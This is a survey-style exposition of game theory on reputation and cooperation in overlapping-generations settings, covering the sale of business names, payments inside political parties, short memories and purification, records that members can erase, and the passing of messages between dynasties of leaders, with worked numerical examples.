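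Suppose each owner buys the name from the previous one, and customers trust a name only if none of its owners has ever cheated. An owner who buys the name for V and sells it for V ends up with 1 by being honest and 2 − V by cheating, since nobody will buy a name that customers don't trust. More generally, if cheating brings in an extra g, the owner stays honest when V is at least g. The price the owner paid doesn't affect this choice, because that money is already spent.

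The successor pays because customers will trust the name and because a later successor will buy it in turn. If each owner sells the name one period after buying it, an owner is honest if δV ≥ 1, and a successor is willing to buy if 1 + δV − V ≥ 0, which means that the price V can't exceed 1/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.9, any price between 1.11 and 10 satisfies both conditions. Such a price exists whenever δ is at least 1/2, which is also the condition for a permanent owner to stay honest under grim trigger, so a line of short-lived owners can be as trustworthy as one owner who never leaves.

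But the name has value only because people expect it to. If customers trust nobody, the name is worthless and every owner cheats, which confirms the customers' distrust. Hakenes and Peitz (2006), in *Observable Reputation Trading*, regard these multiple equilibria as a shortcoming of Kreps's model.

Establishing a new name must also be costly. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, considers a permanent seller who can cheat, drop its name and start again under a new one. If customers trust new names immediately, the seller loses nothing by doing this, so trust cannot be sustained. If they trust only sellers who have first spent A on something like advertising, the seller stays honest when A exceeds g/δ. The same condition applies to owners who plan to sell, because nobody would pay more than A for an existing name if they could establish a new one for A.

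If a successor can't tell whether the owner cheated, the owner can sell the name for the same price either way. Honesty would no longer raise the price, so owners would cheat, and a successor who understood this would pay nothing for the name. A public record of complaints can therefore help keep owners honest, even if nobody ever fines them.

### When customers cannot see the sale

In Kreps's model, all owners are equally able and have the same reason to be honest. If some are more competent than others, a customer who sees that a business has changed hands may stop relying on its record. Tadelis (1999) showed in *What's in a Name?* that there are always buyers for good names if customers cannot see changes of ownership. If nobody bought names, every owner with a good record would have earned it, so customers would pay that owner more than a newcomer. A newcomer would therefore gain by buying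 a good name.

In *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (2002), Tadelis added a choice of effort. Some owners are good, while opportunistic ones succeed only if they make an effort. Customers pay in advance and see only the successes and failures under each name. An owner who fails can switch to a new name for free, but customers pay less for services under a new name, which makes failure costly.

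Suppose customers pay 60 for a service under a successful name and 50 under a new one. A successful name then sells for 10. A young owner who succeeds can keep the name and earn 10 more next period, and an old owner who succeeds can sell it for 10. Effort that raises the chance of success by 0.4 is therefore worth 4 to either owner, so both have the same incentive to work.

Hidden sales also make a good name less informative. In Tadelis's two-period version, suppose half of the owners are good and succeed 80% of the time, while the others make no effort and always fail. Customers value a success at 1. Without sales, only good owners have successful names, so customers pay 0.80 for a service under such a name and 0.30 under a new one. If newcomers of both types are equally likely to buy successful names, these prices become 0.60 and 0.27. The reward for success falls from 0.50 to 0.33 for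 young owners but rises from nothing to 0.33 for retiring owners.

The market can't ensure that only good owners buy good names. If only good owners bought them, customers would pay a large premium for services sold under those names. Opportunistic newcomers would then outbid everyone else, because they have worse prospects without a name.

Economists disagree about whether owners should be free to sell business names. Tadelis found that total surplus can fall if customers observe the sales, because the market for names may collapse, which weakens the incentive to work. But Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation*, found that owners who can sell their trademarks earn smaller premiums for good performance while they are active. If owners discount the future, a large payment on retirement doesn't make up for the smaller premiums, and all owners are worse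 off. In their model, a ban on trademark sales improves welfare when starting a business is expensive.

A reputation can also be sold when customers see the sale. Hakenes and Peitz study German doctors, whose patients will almost certainly notice when a new doctor takes over. Privately insured patients bring in higher fees and are more likely to switch practices. A bad new doctor loses many of them after one period, so good doctors, who keep them, bid more for practices with many such patients. Patients who stay after a sale are therefore right to expect another good doctor. Doctors in this model cannot change their quality, so it does not show that the prospect of a sale makes them work harder before retirement.

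Bar-Isaac (2004) argues in *Something to Prove* that a senior professional with an established reputation cannot credibly promise to work hard when working alone. Working with juniors whose ability is still uncertain gives the senior a reason to protect the firm's reputation, because the senior can later sell them the firm.

### A party that pays its president

Political parties face a similar problem when a leader cannot stand for office again. *An Overlapping Generations Model of Electoral Competition* (Alesina and Spear, 1987) considers two parties with different ideal policies. Each politician is active for two terms and, if their party is in power, serves as vice-president in the first and president in the second. A moderate policy would attract more voters, but a president in their last term has no reason to follow one. Voters foresee this and ignore promises of moderation, so each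 party follows its ideal policy whenever it is in power.

Alesina and Spear's solution is for the vice-president to pay the president to be moderate. The payment must equal what the president loses by giving up their ideal policy. The vice-president pays because moderation improves their chance of winning the next election, and because they expect the next vice-president to pay them in turn.

For example, suppose policies lie on a line from 0 to 1, with the party's ideal at 1 and its rival's at 0. A politician's loss from a policy is the square of its distance from their ideal, and holding office is worth 0.5. The president loses 0.04 by moving from 1 to 0.8, so the vice-president has to pay the president 0.04. The vice-president also loses 0.04 from the more moderate policy, for a total loss of 0.08. If moderation raises the party's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent, it is worth 0.1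 × (0.5 + 1) = 0.15 to the vice-president, because winning brings office and avoids a loss of 1 from the rival's policy. The payment is worthwhile even with some discounting.

The vice-president might be tempted to keep the money once the president has been moderate. A rule that vice-presidents pay only presidents who paid their own predecessors would not deter this directly, because the later payment only compensates for moderation, and an unpaid president can follow the ideal policy instead. But if voters knew the next president would go unpaid, they would expect that policy, and the party would lose the extra 10 percentage points. The arrangement therefore works best when voters can tell whether the party keeps its internal promises. Alesina and Spear note that the arrangement collapses if vice-presidents don't expect to be repaid, just as money becomes worthless if nobody expects others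 to accept it.

The payment can be in services instead of cash. Junior members may campaign for the party hoping that others will do the same for them, and supporters may provide services to a president after retirement. If presidents can serve two terms, the party could charge candidates an entry fee as a bond and return it after the second term.

These payments bring the parties' policies closer together but generally don't make them identical. Two permanent, patient parties could agree on a single compromise policy, which would protect each from the risk of living under the other's ideal. With payments inside each party, the winner is paid enough to be as well off as under their own ideal policy, so winning remains much better than losing. Alesina and Spear show that full agreement may be impossible even when politicians do not discount the future.

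### Leaving at an unknown date

A member who doesn't know when they will leave may cooperate without any final payment. Suppose each player in a prisoner's dilemma has the same chance of leaving after every period, and a newcomer who knows the record takes their place. Everyone uses grim trigger, and nobody discounts the future. A player who defects gains 1 now and loses 1 in each further period of their stay. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting if the player expects to stay, on average, at least one further period.

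If players have a 10 per cent chance of leaving each period, those of every age can expect nine further periods, so defecting gains them 1 and loses them an expected 9. Cooperation is possible as long as the chance of leaving is no more than 1/2.

A risk that rises with age makes cooperation harder to sustain, as the following example shows.

| Period of stay | Chance of leaving afterwards | Expected further periods | Enough to deter defection? |
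|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 2.27 | Yes |
| Second | 20% | 1.52 | Yes |
| Third | 40% | 0.90 | No |
| Fourth | 60% | 0.50 | No |
| Fifth and later | 80% | 0.25 | No |

Players in their third period defect, even though they will probably stay for a fourth, because their risk of leaving is about to rise. If the risk were constant at 40 per cent, they could expect 1.5 further periods and would cooperate. The average stay is 3.27 periods. A constant risk of about 31 per cent would give the same average, but players of every age would cooperate.

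The first two rows assume that cooperation continues at later ages. If players defect from their third period onward and their partners defect in return, players in their second period have no future cooperation to lose, so they defect too. Newcomers then do the same, and cooperation unravels even though no player knows that they are in their last period.

Cooperation can more easily survive a rising risk that the game will end if players can cooperate by degrees. Benoît and Krishna describe work by Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995) on games in which the chance of continuing falls towards zero for everyone. If the players have only a few possible actions and the stage game has one equilibrium, cooperation eventually becomes impossible and then unravels backwards from that point. But two competing firms, for example, can each reduce output slightly and lose almost no profit, so even a small chance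 of future cooperation can sustain a small reduction. The chance of continuing must not fall too quickly, but cooperation can survive even if it halves every period.

A payment on leaving that defectors forfeit can also deter defection. In the table, players who have reached their fifth period expect to lose only 0.25 in future cooperation by defecting, so a payment of 0.75 is just enough to deter them. It also deters younger players, who would lose the later cooperation that the payment makes possible. If players knew which period was their last, the payment would have to be at least 1.

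## When newcomers cannot see the past

In the pension game, grim trigger sustains giving because every player knows whether anyone has ever kept instead of giving. Newcomers usually know much less. People starting work may know how today's pensioners treated their own parents, but they probably don't know what happened four generations earlier.

Suppose each player sees only the predecessor's choice. The payoffs are still 50 for giving and receiving, 15 for only giving, 70 for only receiving and 30 for neither. Tit-for-tat requires knowing only the predecessor's choice, but nobody would carry out its punishments, because the successor cannot tell a player who punishes a refusal from an offender.

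No other rule sustains giving either, unless players randomise. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara choose in that order. Cara sees Ben's choice but not Ann's, so Ben's payoff depends only on his own choice and Cara's response to it. Depending on that response, he gets 50 or 15 if he gives and 70 or 30 if he keeps. The payoffs from giving and keeping are never equal, so the same choice is better for him whatever Ann did. Ann foresees that Ben will treat her the same way whether she gives or keeps, so she keeps, and so does everyone else.

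Seeing a little further back doesn't help. If players see the last three choices, Ben, Cara and Dan all know what Ann did. Dan's successor doesn't, so Dan has no reason to respond to Ann's choice. Cara knows that Dan will ignore it, so she ignores it too, and then so does Ben. The same argument works for a memory of thirty choices or three hundred. Bhaskar proved in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model* (1998) that even mild limits on information rule out transfers when players don't randomise.

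### What a record must contain

A player can tell an offence from a justified punishment by counting the refusals since the last gift. If the count is odd, the latest refusal was an offence and the player should keep. If it is even, the latest refusal was a punishment and the player should give. Offerman and colleagues call this the defector-detector principle, and two of the 77 students in their experiment wrote down a version of it.

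The run of refusals can be longer than any fixed memory. Suppose players see only the last two choices, and one player sees two refusals. The player doesn't know how long the run is, and so cannot tell whether the last refusal was justified. If the rule is to give after two refusals, the player would rather keep, because the successor will also see two refusals and give, and the player gets 70 instead of 50. If the rule is to keep, the player would rather give, because the successor will see a gift and give in return, and the player gets 50 instead of 30.

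A single mark of good or bad standing can replace the long record if somebody updates it correctly. A player gets good standing by giving to a predecessor in good standing or by giving nothing to one in bad standing. Any other choice puts the player in bad standing. Each player needs to know only the predecessor's standing.

| Predecessor's standing | Player gives | Player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Good** | 50 | 30 |
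| **Bad** | 15 | 70 |

Players therefore want to support predecessors in good standing and punish the others. The mark is only a yes or a no, but each new mark depends on the previous one, so an event from any number of generations ago can still affect it.

*Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025) studies a simpler mark. Each member acts once when young, with an old partner, and once when old, with a young partner. Anyone who defects against a cooperator receives a stigma, which the next partner sees, but defecting against a defector leaves no mark. Honest members cooperate with unmarked partners and defect against marked ones. The rest are strategic. They always defect when old, but may cooperate when young to keep a clear record.

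Here even a short record helps newcomers predict what their partner will do. Only strategic members acquire a stigma, so an old partner with a stigma will certainly defect, while one without it may be honest.

Cooperation can still depend on expectations. Suppose the payoff is 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and 3 for defecting against a cooperator. If 55 per cent of members are honest, there is a stable equilibrium in which all strategic young members cooperate with unmarked partners and another in which none do. Best responses lead to the cooperative equilibrium if people expect more than 45 per cent of strategic young members to cooperate. If 60 per cent of members are honest, this threshold falls to 24 per cent.

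### Letting a coin decide

Players who randomise can sustain giving in the pension game even if they see only their predecessor's choice. Suppose each player gives for certain after a gift and with probability 1/2 after a refusal. A player who gives will receive support and get 50. A player who keeps has an even chance of support and expects 70/2 + 30/2 = 50. Since both choices yield 50 on average, players are willing to follow the rule, including randomising after a refusal. Everyone gives, and a mistaken refusal causes only one more refusal on average.

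If players give with probability p after a gift and q after a refusal, giving yields 15 + 35p and keeping yields 30 + 40q. Any p and q that make these payoffs equal form an equilibrium. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.325, for example, each player expects 43. As p rises from 3/7 to 1, the expected payoff in equilibrium rises from 30 to 50. Bhaskar concludes that mixed strategies restore a version of the folk theorem even when players have little information.

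In these equilibria, a player who has seen a gift and one who has seen a refusal face the same two payoffs, yet the rule requires them to behave differently. They comply only because they are indifferent between the two choices.

### Why small shocks destroy the equilibrium

The economist John Harsanyi suggested in 1973 that we interpret randomisation as the result of small private differences in payoffs. In a game of heads or tails, a player who is otherwise indifferent may slightly prefer heads one day and tails the next. The player follows this preference, but opponents can't see it, so the choice looks to them like a coin toss. Purification is a test based on this idea. A mixed equilibrium passes if players would behave nearly the same way when small, private random shocks are added to each player's payoffs.

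To apply the test to the pension game, suppose each player's payoff from giving changes by a random amount z between −1 and 1, which only that player knows. If the successor gives with probability p after a gift and q after a refusal, a player gives when

15 + 35p + z > 30 + 40q.

The predecessor's choice doesn't appear in this condition. The shock can make a player give on some occasions and keep on others, but the probability of giving is the same after a gift as after a refusal. The same is true of the successor, so p must equal q. Keeping is then better by 15 + 5p before the shock, and a shock of at most 1 cannot make up the difference, so everyone keeps.

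Bhaskar proved that the equilibria with transfers unravel in this way. Zero transfers are then the only rationalizable outcome, meaning the only one possible if players are rational, believe the others are rational, and so on.

Grim trigger with a full record passes the same test, because a player's two choices always differ in payoff by at least 15 and a small shock cannot outweigh this difference.

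### Other games with short memories

*An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability* (Yoon, 2001) shows that the difficulty extends beyond pension schemes. In a simple overlapping-generations model, cooperation is impossible for certain classes of games if new entrants can observe only recent history.

The prisoner's dilemma with two roles and two-period lives shows how a short memory can cause problems in other settings. One player is young and one is old in each period, and the old player always defects. A young player who cooperates gets 0 while young and, in old age, gets 3 if the next young player cooperates and 1 otherwise. The lifetime payoffs are as follows.

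| | Next young player cooperates | Next young player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Young player cooperates** | 3 | 1 |
| **Young player defects** | 4 | 2 |

This is the pension game with different numbers. With a full record, the young can sustain cooperation and get 3 each instead of 2. If newcomers see only a fixed number of past periods and don't randomise, all of them defect.

Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013) proved a much more general result in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*. They showed that only Markov equilibria survive purification in games where players move one at a time and every player, except possibly one, has a limited life and cannot see events beyond some point in the past. In a Markov equilibrium, players respond only to facts that affect present or future payoffs, such as how much food is in store. They ignore who helped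 whom if it no longer affects payoffs. In the pension game, the only Markov equilibrium is for everyone to keep.

The proof generalizes the reasoning about Ann's choice. The last player who can respond to an old event has no reason to do so, because no later player will respond to it. If two actions were equally good for that player, they could still base their choice on the event, but the shocks almost always break such ties. The player before them therefore has no reason to respond either, and so on back to the event itself.

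Gifts of variable size don't solve the problem. In the square-root example, the young have 10 and the old have nothing. Suppose each young person who sees a gift of x, up to 5, gives (4.47 − √(10 − x))². Someone who gives 5 then receives 5, and someone who gives nothing receives 1.72. Every gift up to 5 yields the same lifetime utility, 4.47, so the young are willing to follow the rule without randomising, and they need to see only one previous gift. But if people differ slightly in how much they value consumption in old age, and only they know their own valuation, each has a favourite gift that doesn't depend on what the predecessor gave. People then receive the same support whatever they gave, so they stop giving.

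A permanent member with a perfect memory wouldn't help either. Bhaskar and colleagues discuss a shop that faces a new potential competitor each period, who sees only what happened in the previous period. Suppose the shop gets 1 if the competitor stays out, 0 if it shares the market and −1 if it fights. An entrant gains 1 if the shop shares and loses 1 if it fights. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, there is an equilibrium in which competitors stay out and the shop would fight an entrant half the time. If the shop shares the market, the next competitor enters with probability 0.56.

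Private shocks destroy this equilibrium too. The shop remembers everything, but it has no reason to act on older events that the next competitor won't know about. Each competitor therefore expects the same response whether the shop fought the last entrant or shared the market with it, and so ignores what the shop did. The shop gains nothing by fighting, so it shares the market and competitors always enter.

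### Is the test too strict?

Bhaskar and colleagues regard purification as an uncontroversial requirement, since no model describes people's payoffs exactly. Their version is also lenient, because an equilibrium passes if players still behave in nearly the same way under at least one suitable kind of small shock.

However, the result depends on players having no taste for reciprocity, and even a very slight one can make the coin-toss strategy work again. Suppose players in the pension game gain an extra 0.1 from giving to someone who gave, and lose 0.1 from giving to someone who kept. If the random shocks are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, players can, in equilibrium, give for certain after a gift and with probability just under 1/2 after a refusal. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the predecessor's choice now affects payoffs directly. But the theorem is a weaker guide to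 real people, because many of them would rather help someone generous.

### Simultaneous moves and blurred records

Players who move at the same time can support each other's punishments. The four-period prisoner's dilemma shows how little memory this may require. Each overlap there lasts two periods, and the older player leaves after the second. Consider this rule:

- In the first period of an overlap, both players cooperate if, in the previous overlap, both players cooperated in the first period and the younger one cooperated in the second.
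- In the second period, the younger player cooperates if both cooperated in the first. The older player defects.
- In all other cases, both players defect.

Newcomers need to know only what happened in the two periods before they arrived. The payoffs from following this rule and from breaking it are each the same as when any defection ended cooperation for good, so without discounting, players are strictly better off following it.

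After an offence, neither player can restore cooperation alone, because both would have to cooperate in the same period. Each defects because the other is defecting. In the pension game, a single player can restore giving, which is why punishments there are hard to sustain. Every incentive in the four-period rule is strict, so small shocks don't affect it. The two-period version lacks this protection because the old player always defects, which leaves the young player to carry out punishments alone.

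Mailath and Olszewski (2011), in *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring*, proved a folk theorem in which permanent players use strict strategies that depend only on a fixed number of recent periods. Bhaskar and colleagues accept that their own theorem does not extend to simultaneous moves. They point out that important economic decisions rarely happen at exactly the same instant, but what matters is whether people know each other's choices when they act. They think their theorem fits decisions to invest or enter a market better than everyday price competition.

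Less precise information can also help. Bhaskar and colleagues give an example in which each player sees only how many of the last two players gave, without knowing which. In the pension game, suppose players give if they see two gifts and keep otherwise. Giving then earns a player 50 after seeing two gifts and 15 after seeing none, while keeping earns 30 in both cases.

The difficult case is a player who sees one gift. If the predecessor gave and the player before that kept, giving would bring the count back to two and yield 50. If the predecessor kept, the successor will keep whatever the player does, so giving yields only 15. Keeping is therefore better if the player thinks the probability that the predecessor kept is more than 4/7.

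That belief is reasonable because this history requires only one departure from the rule, while the other requires two. A player who could see the order of the choices would sometimes want to forgive, which would undo the punishment. The blurred record prevents this by hiding the order. Because the incentives are strict, the equilibrium also survives small shocks.

Bhaskar and Thomas (2019), in *Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory*, apply a similar idea to defaults that disappear from the record after a fixed time. Borrowers repay if lenders exclude defaulters for long enough. But a defaulter whose record is about to become clean has a good reason to repay, so lending to that person is profitable. If lenders make these loans, exclusion ends one period earlier. The same reasoning then applies to the period before, and so on until no exclusion remains.

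A credit bureau can prevent this by reporting only that someone has defaulted, without saying when. Bhaskar and Thomas (2017) explain in *The Design of Credit Information Systems* that lenders then cannot pick out the borrowers who are nearing rehabilitation. Recent defaulters are more likely to default again, which makes lending to anyone with a reported default unattractive.

### When members can erase their own records

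A record may also be incomplete because its subject has erased part of it. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2025) considers a large population in which each member meets a new partner every period and sees the partner's record, but not how long the partner has been a member. Some members leave at random after each period, and newcomers with empty records replace them. Members can erase any entry from their own record but can't invent one. Pei proved that, for any given level of patience, members almost never cooperate if they live long enough.

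A calculation with the standard prisoner's dilemma shows why. Let δ, which here reflects both impatience and the risk of leaving, be 0.95. A member's future is then worth between 20, if they get 1 in every period, and 60, if they get 3 in every period.

A member who erases each new entry can always present the same record next period as today, so defecting never makes the member's prospects worse. Cooperating lowers the member's payoff by 1 now, so the member will do it only if it raises the value of the future by at least 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Over a whole life, this value can rise by at most 40. A member will therefore cooperate at most 38 times on average, which is less than 4 per cent of a stay of 1,000 periods and less than 0.4 per cent of a stay of 10,000.

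In the folk theorems, longer lives help sustain cooperation because members have more to lose, and the same threat can deter them in every period. Members who can erase their records have nothing to lose by defecting. They must be rewarded for cooperating with higher status, and eventually they can rise no further. A longer life mainly adds periods after that point, when they have no reason to cooperate.

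Members with lives of moderate length can sometimes sustain a little cooperation. Suppose a cooperator whose partner defects gets 0.5 instead of 0, so that cooperating lowers a member's payoff by 1 against a cooperator but by only 0.5 against a defector. Pei constructs an equilibrium for games of this kind in which members are juniors until they first cooperate and seniors afterwards. Seniors always defect, while juniors always cooperate with seniors and sometimes with each other.

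If members stay for ten periods on average and discount the future by a further 5 per cent per period, about 11 per cent of them are juniors. Becoming a senior is then worth 0.59 to a junior, more than the 0.5 a junior gives up by cooperating with a senior. If members stay for 100 periods, only about 1 per cent are juniors. Seniors then so rarely meet someone who will cooperate with them that becoming a senior is worth at most 0.32, and the equilibrium no longer holds. Even when it does hold, each member cooperates at most once.

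With the standard payoffs, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 whatever the partner does. Pei shows that no one then cooperates in any purifiable equilibrium, however long members live. Members with the best records always defect. Anyone willing to cooperate with them would be at least as willing to cooperate with everyone else, so a better record does not lead to better treatment.

Members who can add entries but not erase them also stop cooperating if they live long enough and the record sometimes misreports what they did. If the record is always accurate, they can sustain full cooperation by defecting whenever either partner's record contains a defection.

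Pei's main application is online reviews, where a restaurant might pay a dissatisfied customer to remove a complaint. In an earlier draft, Pei (2024) cites a finding that only 0.07 per cent of eBay reviews were negative, although a survey found that a much larger share of buyers were dissatisfied.

Erasing records can be useful if members don't control the erasure. *Memory and Markets*, by Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, studies a market in which each seller's quality changes over time. When average quality is low, permanent records cause trade to break down, while deleting records after a suitable time can sustain trade. The best policy in the model keeps positive records for a short time and negative ones for longer, but not forever.

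## When newcomers learn the past from their predecessors

A newcomer with no record to read can still ask someone who was there. In the pension game, suppose Cara can't see whether Ben supported Ann, so she asks him. If she supports anyone who claims to have given, Ben will say he gave whether or not he did, because support is worth 35 to him if he gave and 40 if he kept. Cara therefore learns nothing from his answer. In one version of Pei's model, members can likewise add entries to their own records.

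Ann knows what Ben did, and she seems a better witness because her own payoff doesn't depend on how Cara treats him, but for the same reason she has no incentive to tell the truth either. If reporting is free, she loses nothing by being honest, so an equilibrium can have her report truthfully. That equilibrium fails if a report costs her 0.01, or if Ben offers her 0.01 to vouch for him.

### Managers who care about their successors

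In *Organizations and overlapping generations games*, Lagunoff and Matsui (2004) consider organizations that deal with each other through a series of managers. Each manager replaces a predecessor who had the same preferences and choices. Managers know only what others tell them about events before their entry, and nobody can verify these messages. Lagunoff and Matsui (2001), in a paper of the same title, specify that managers enter asynchronously, so no two managers in office at the same time started on the same date.

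For many games, the folk theorem fails if managers know nothing about the past. If sending a message is costly, communication restores the theorem only when managers care somewhat about their successors.

The four-period prisoner's dilemma shows why such concern is needed. B1 gives A1 a final reward in period 4 because A2, who replaces A1, would otherwise punish B1. But only A1 can tell A2 what B1 did. If A1 cares nothing for A2 and reporting lowers A1's payoff even slightly, A1 leaves without reporting. B1 can then withhold the reward without being punished, and cooperation unravels.

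Concern for the successor can also undermine cooperation. Suppose B1 has defected and A1 cares about A2. If A1 reports the offence, everyone defects from then on and A2 gets 4 over a lifetime. If A1 vouches for B1, A2 gets 7. A1 therefore hides the offence, and B1, expecting this, commits it. If A1 were indifferent to A2 and lost nothing by talking, A1 might have told the truth and kept cooperation going. Lagunoff and Matsui warn that altruism can destroy cooperation in this way unless the sanctions have a special form.

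In these equilibria, managers sometimes carry out a punishment long after both the offender and the victim have left. The threat of this delayed punishment can deter a departing manager who cares about later managers of the same organization. The punishment also need not fall on the next manager of the organization that reports the offence.

Their main theorem requires either small communication costs or a large enough weight on successors' payoffs. If a report is worth 2 to the successor and the predecessor puts a weight of 0.05 on the successor's payoff, the predecessor will bear a cost of up to 0.1 to send it. A very small weight is enough if communication costs are close to zero. The theorem also requires public messages, so that all the managers who must take part in a sanction hear the same report. Under these conditions, the managers can sustain the usual folk-theorem payoffs, with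 the same payoffs in every period.

Private messages can also work if the sender stays in the organization. In *Folk Theorems for Infinitely Repeated Games Played by Organizations with Short-Lived Members* (Kobayashi, 2007), members act for their organization during the first half of their lives, then brief a newcomer and stay for the second half. The member who gave the briefing is still there when the newcomer acts on it, and Kobayashi proves that folk theorems hold.

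### Public reports and cover-ups

A dynasty is a line of successors in one role, each of whom cares about the payoffs of those who hold it later. In the simplest version, each member plays for one period and weights the next member's payoff by δ, the following member's by δ², and so on. The discount factor δ then measures altruism instead of patience.

Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff (2006), in *A “Super” Folk Theorem for Dynastic Repeated Games*, explain that a game between dynasties has the same equilibria as a game between permanent players if every member knows the full history. Checking a permanent player's strategy only requires asking whether the player could gain by departing from it in one period and then returning to it, and each member of a dynasty faces exactly that choice. The result holds for any timetable of entry and exit, provided that no dynasty dies out. Strong enough altruism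 therefore removes the problem of the last period, but newcomers still need to know what happened before they arrived.

Anderlini and Lagunoff (2005), in *Communication in dynastic repeated games*, ask whether public reports can tell newcomers what happened before they entered. If reports are free and everyone makes them at the same time, they can support the same payoffs as a perfect memory. With three or more dynasties, newcomers can compare the accounts. If two members report that a third defected and the third denies it, the newcomers believe the other two, so a single liar cannot change what they believe.

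If members speak one after another, they are tempted to "whitewash" the past. Suppose two dynasties use grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma and one member has just defected. If the members report this honestly, their successors each get 1 per period, but if they falsely report a clean past, their successors each get 2. Once the first speaker has lied, the second has good reason to confirm the lie. This is the restart problem from the pension game, except that the players conceal the defection instead of agreeing to ignore it.

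Anderlini and Lagunoff find that only a "neutral historian", a player who checks the others' reports and is indifferent about the result, can counter this temptation. But if members speak in turn and would rather not send messages, even if that preference matters only when they are otherwise indifferent, the historian won't correct the record. The dynasties can then do no better than the equilibrium payoffs of the stage game, which are 1 each in the prisoner's dilemma.

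They also consider events that leave a trace, which the current members can hide only if they all agree. Dynasties can then sustain the weakly renegotiation-proof payoffs, which come from equilibria where the players would never all prefer the play after one history to the play after another. Grim trigger fails this test because, after a defection, both sides would prefer the play that follows a history with no defection.

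Whether newcomers learn the truth about a defection depends on whether it benefits some current player's successor. A rule that compensates the victim's dynasty meets this condition. If a member of dynasty A defects, A's next member must cooperate for one period while B's next member defects, and then both dynasties cooperate again. B's next member gets 3 instead of 2, so the current member of B refuses to join a cover-up. Defecting gains dynasty A 1 now and loses it 2 in the next period, so the rule deters defection if δ is at least 1/2. Under the same condition, A's next member is willing to accept the punishment, since refusing it would gain 1 and only postpone the loss of 2.

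### How private messages can trap a dynasty

In the "super" folk theorem of Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, players learn about the past only through private messages from their own predecessors. Each player receives a message, acts, sees what everyone else did and then sends a message to their successor.

Every equilibrium between permanent players is still possible when messages are honest. But Anderlini and colleagues show that, under a mild condition on the stage game, three or more dynasties with δ close enough to 1 can sustain any payoffs strictly inside the feasible set, including payoffs below the minmax level. A permanent player would never accept less than the minmax payoff, but a member of a dynasty controls only one period, and later members may not realise that they need to protect themselves.

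The stage game must have a good and a bad combination of actions. Every player must prefer the good combination to the bad one and, when the others play the bad combination, must prefer joining in to playing their part of the good one. A prisoner's dilemma with three or more players qualifies, with universal cooperation as the good combination and universal defection as the bad one.

The following example, with three families who can feud or stay out, shows how the construction works.

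| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| All three feud mildly | −1 each |
| All three feud fiercely | −2 each |
| One feuds mildly, the others fiercely | −3 for the mild one |
| One feuds fiercely, the others mildly | −1 for the fierce one |
| A family stays out | 0 for that family, whatever the others do |

The families can feud mildly forever in equilibrium, even though any family can guarantee itself a payoff of 0 by staying out. If one family feuds fiercely, all of them do so for about two periods, until a public lottery returns them to the mild feud. If a family stays out, all of them feud fiercely forever. With a discount factor of δ = 0.99, a member who stays out gains 1 now but loses 1 in every later period, a total discounted loss of 99.

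The offender's successors could stay out of the fierce feud and get 0, so they need a reason to take part. Suppose a successor hears that the permanent punishment has begun, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the predecessor sent this message by mistake. If the message was a mistake, the other families are still feuding mildly.

Feuding fiercely is the successor's best choice. Staying out instead would gain 2 if the punishment is real but lose about 96 if the message was a mistake, because staying out would trigger the permanent punishment. The expected gain is 1.8 and the expected loss is 9.6. Feuding mildly instead of fiercely would gain about 2 if the message was a mistake but lose 1 if the punishment is real, for an expected gain of 0.2 and an expected loss of 0.9.

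Once the others have acted, the successor knows that the punishment is real and would like the next member to stay out. No message can achieve this, because in this equilibrium the next member interprets every possible message as a reason to feud, either mildly or fiercely. A richer language wouldn't help, since the next member would interpret any new message the same way. The construction needs three families so that a member can recognise the punishment even if one of the others fails to carry it out.

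With four or more dynasties, Anderlini and colleagues prove their theorem under weaker conditions on the stage game, namely that the payoffs have full dimension and some feasible outcome gives everyone more than the minmax payoff. The punishment has to stay hidden from its target. During normal play, a lottery occasionally gives one dynasty the message it would receive if the others were punishing it, so a punished member assumes that this is one of the harmless episodes and learns the truth only after acting. The fourth dynasty makes it possible to tell which of the three punishers has failed to do their part.

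### Two countries that keep returning to war

*Social Memory, Evidence, and Conflict* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2009) applies similar reasoning to two countries, called France and Germany. Social memory here means a society's beliefs about a past that its members did not witness. Each period, a new leader in each country chooses to cooperate, defect or wage war, with these payoffs (France's first).

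| | Germany cooperates | Germany defects | Germany wages war |
|---|---|---|---|
| **France cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | −25, 1 |
| **France defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | −8, −5 |
| **France wages war** | 1, −25 | −5, −8 | −10, −10 |

A country does worse by going to war than by defecting, whatever the other country does. Everyone knows this, and no leader believes a war could be worth winning. A country can guarantee itself at least −8 in every period by defecting, so permanent players could not average less.

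Anderlini and colleagues prove that, with dynasties of leaders, both countries can wage war in all but one of every N periods, for any N, if leaders care enough about the future. With N = 10, the countries fight for nine periods and cooperate in the tenth, for an average payoff of −8.8.

Suppose a French leader refuses to fight in one period. France gets −8 instead of −10, a gain of 2. But in the next three peaceful periods, Germany defects while France cooperates, so France gets −1 instead of 2 each time and loses 9 in all. A leader who cares enough about later leaders therefore chooses to fight.

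This calculation assumes that later French leaders will go back to fighting. If they all defected in every period instead, France would average −7.2 during the punishment. Just after a refusal, a leader who knew about it would have no reason to fight, since another refusal would only restart a punishment that had yet to begin. But when a French leader reports that France broke the rule, the successor assumes that the report is a mistake and that Germany still regards France as innocent. The successor therefore fights in wartime and cooperates in peacetime. When Germany then defects, the French leader in office realises that the report was true and passes the warning on, but the next leader dismisses it too.

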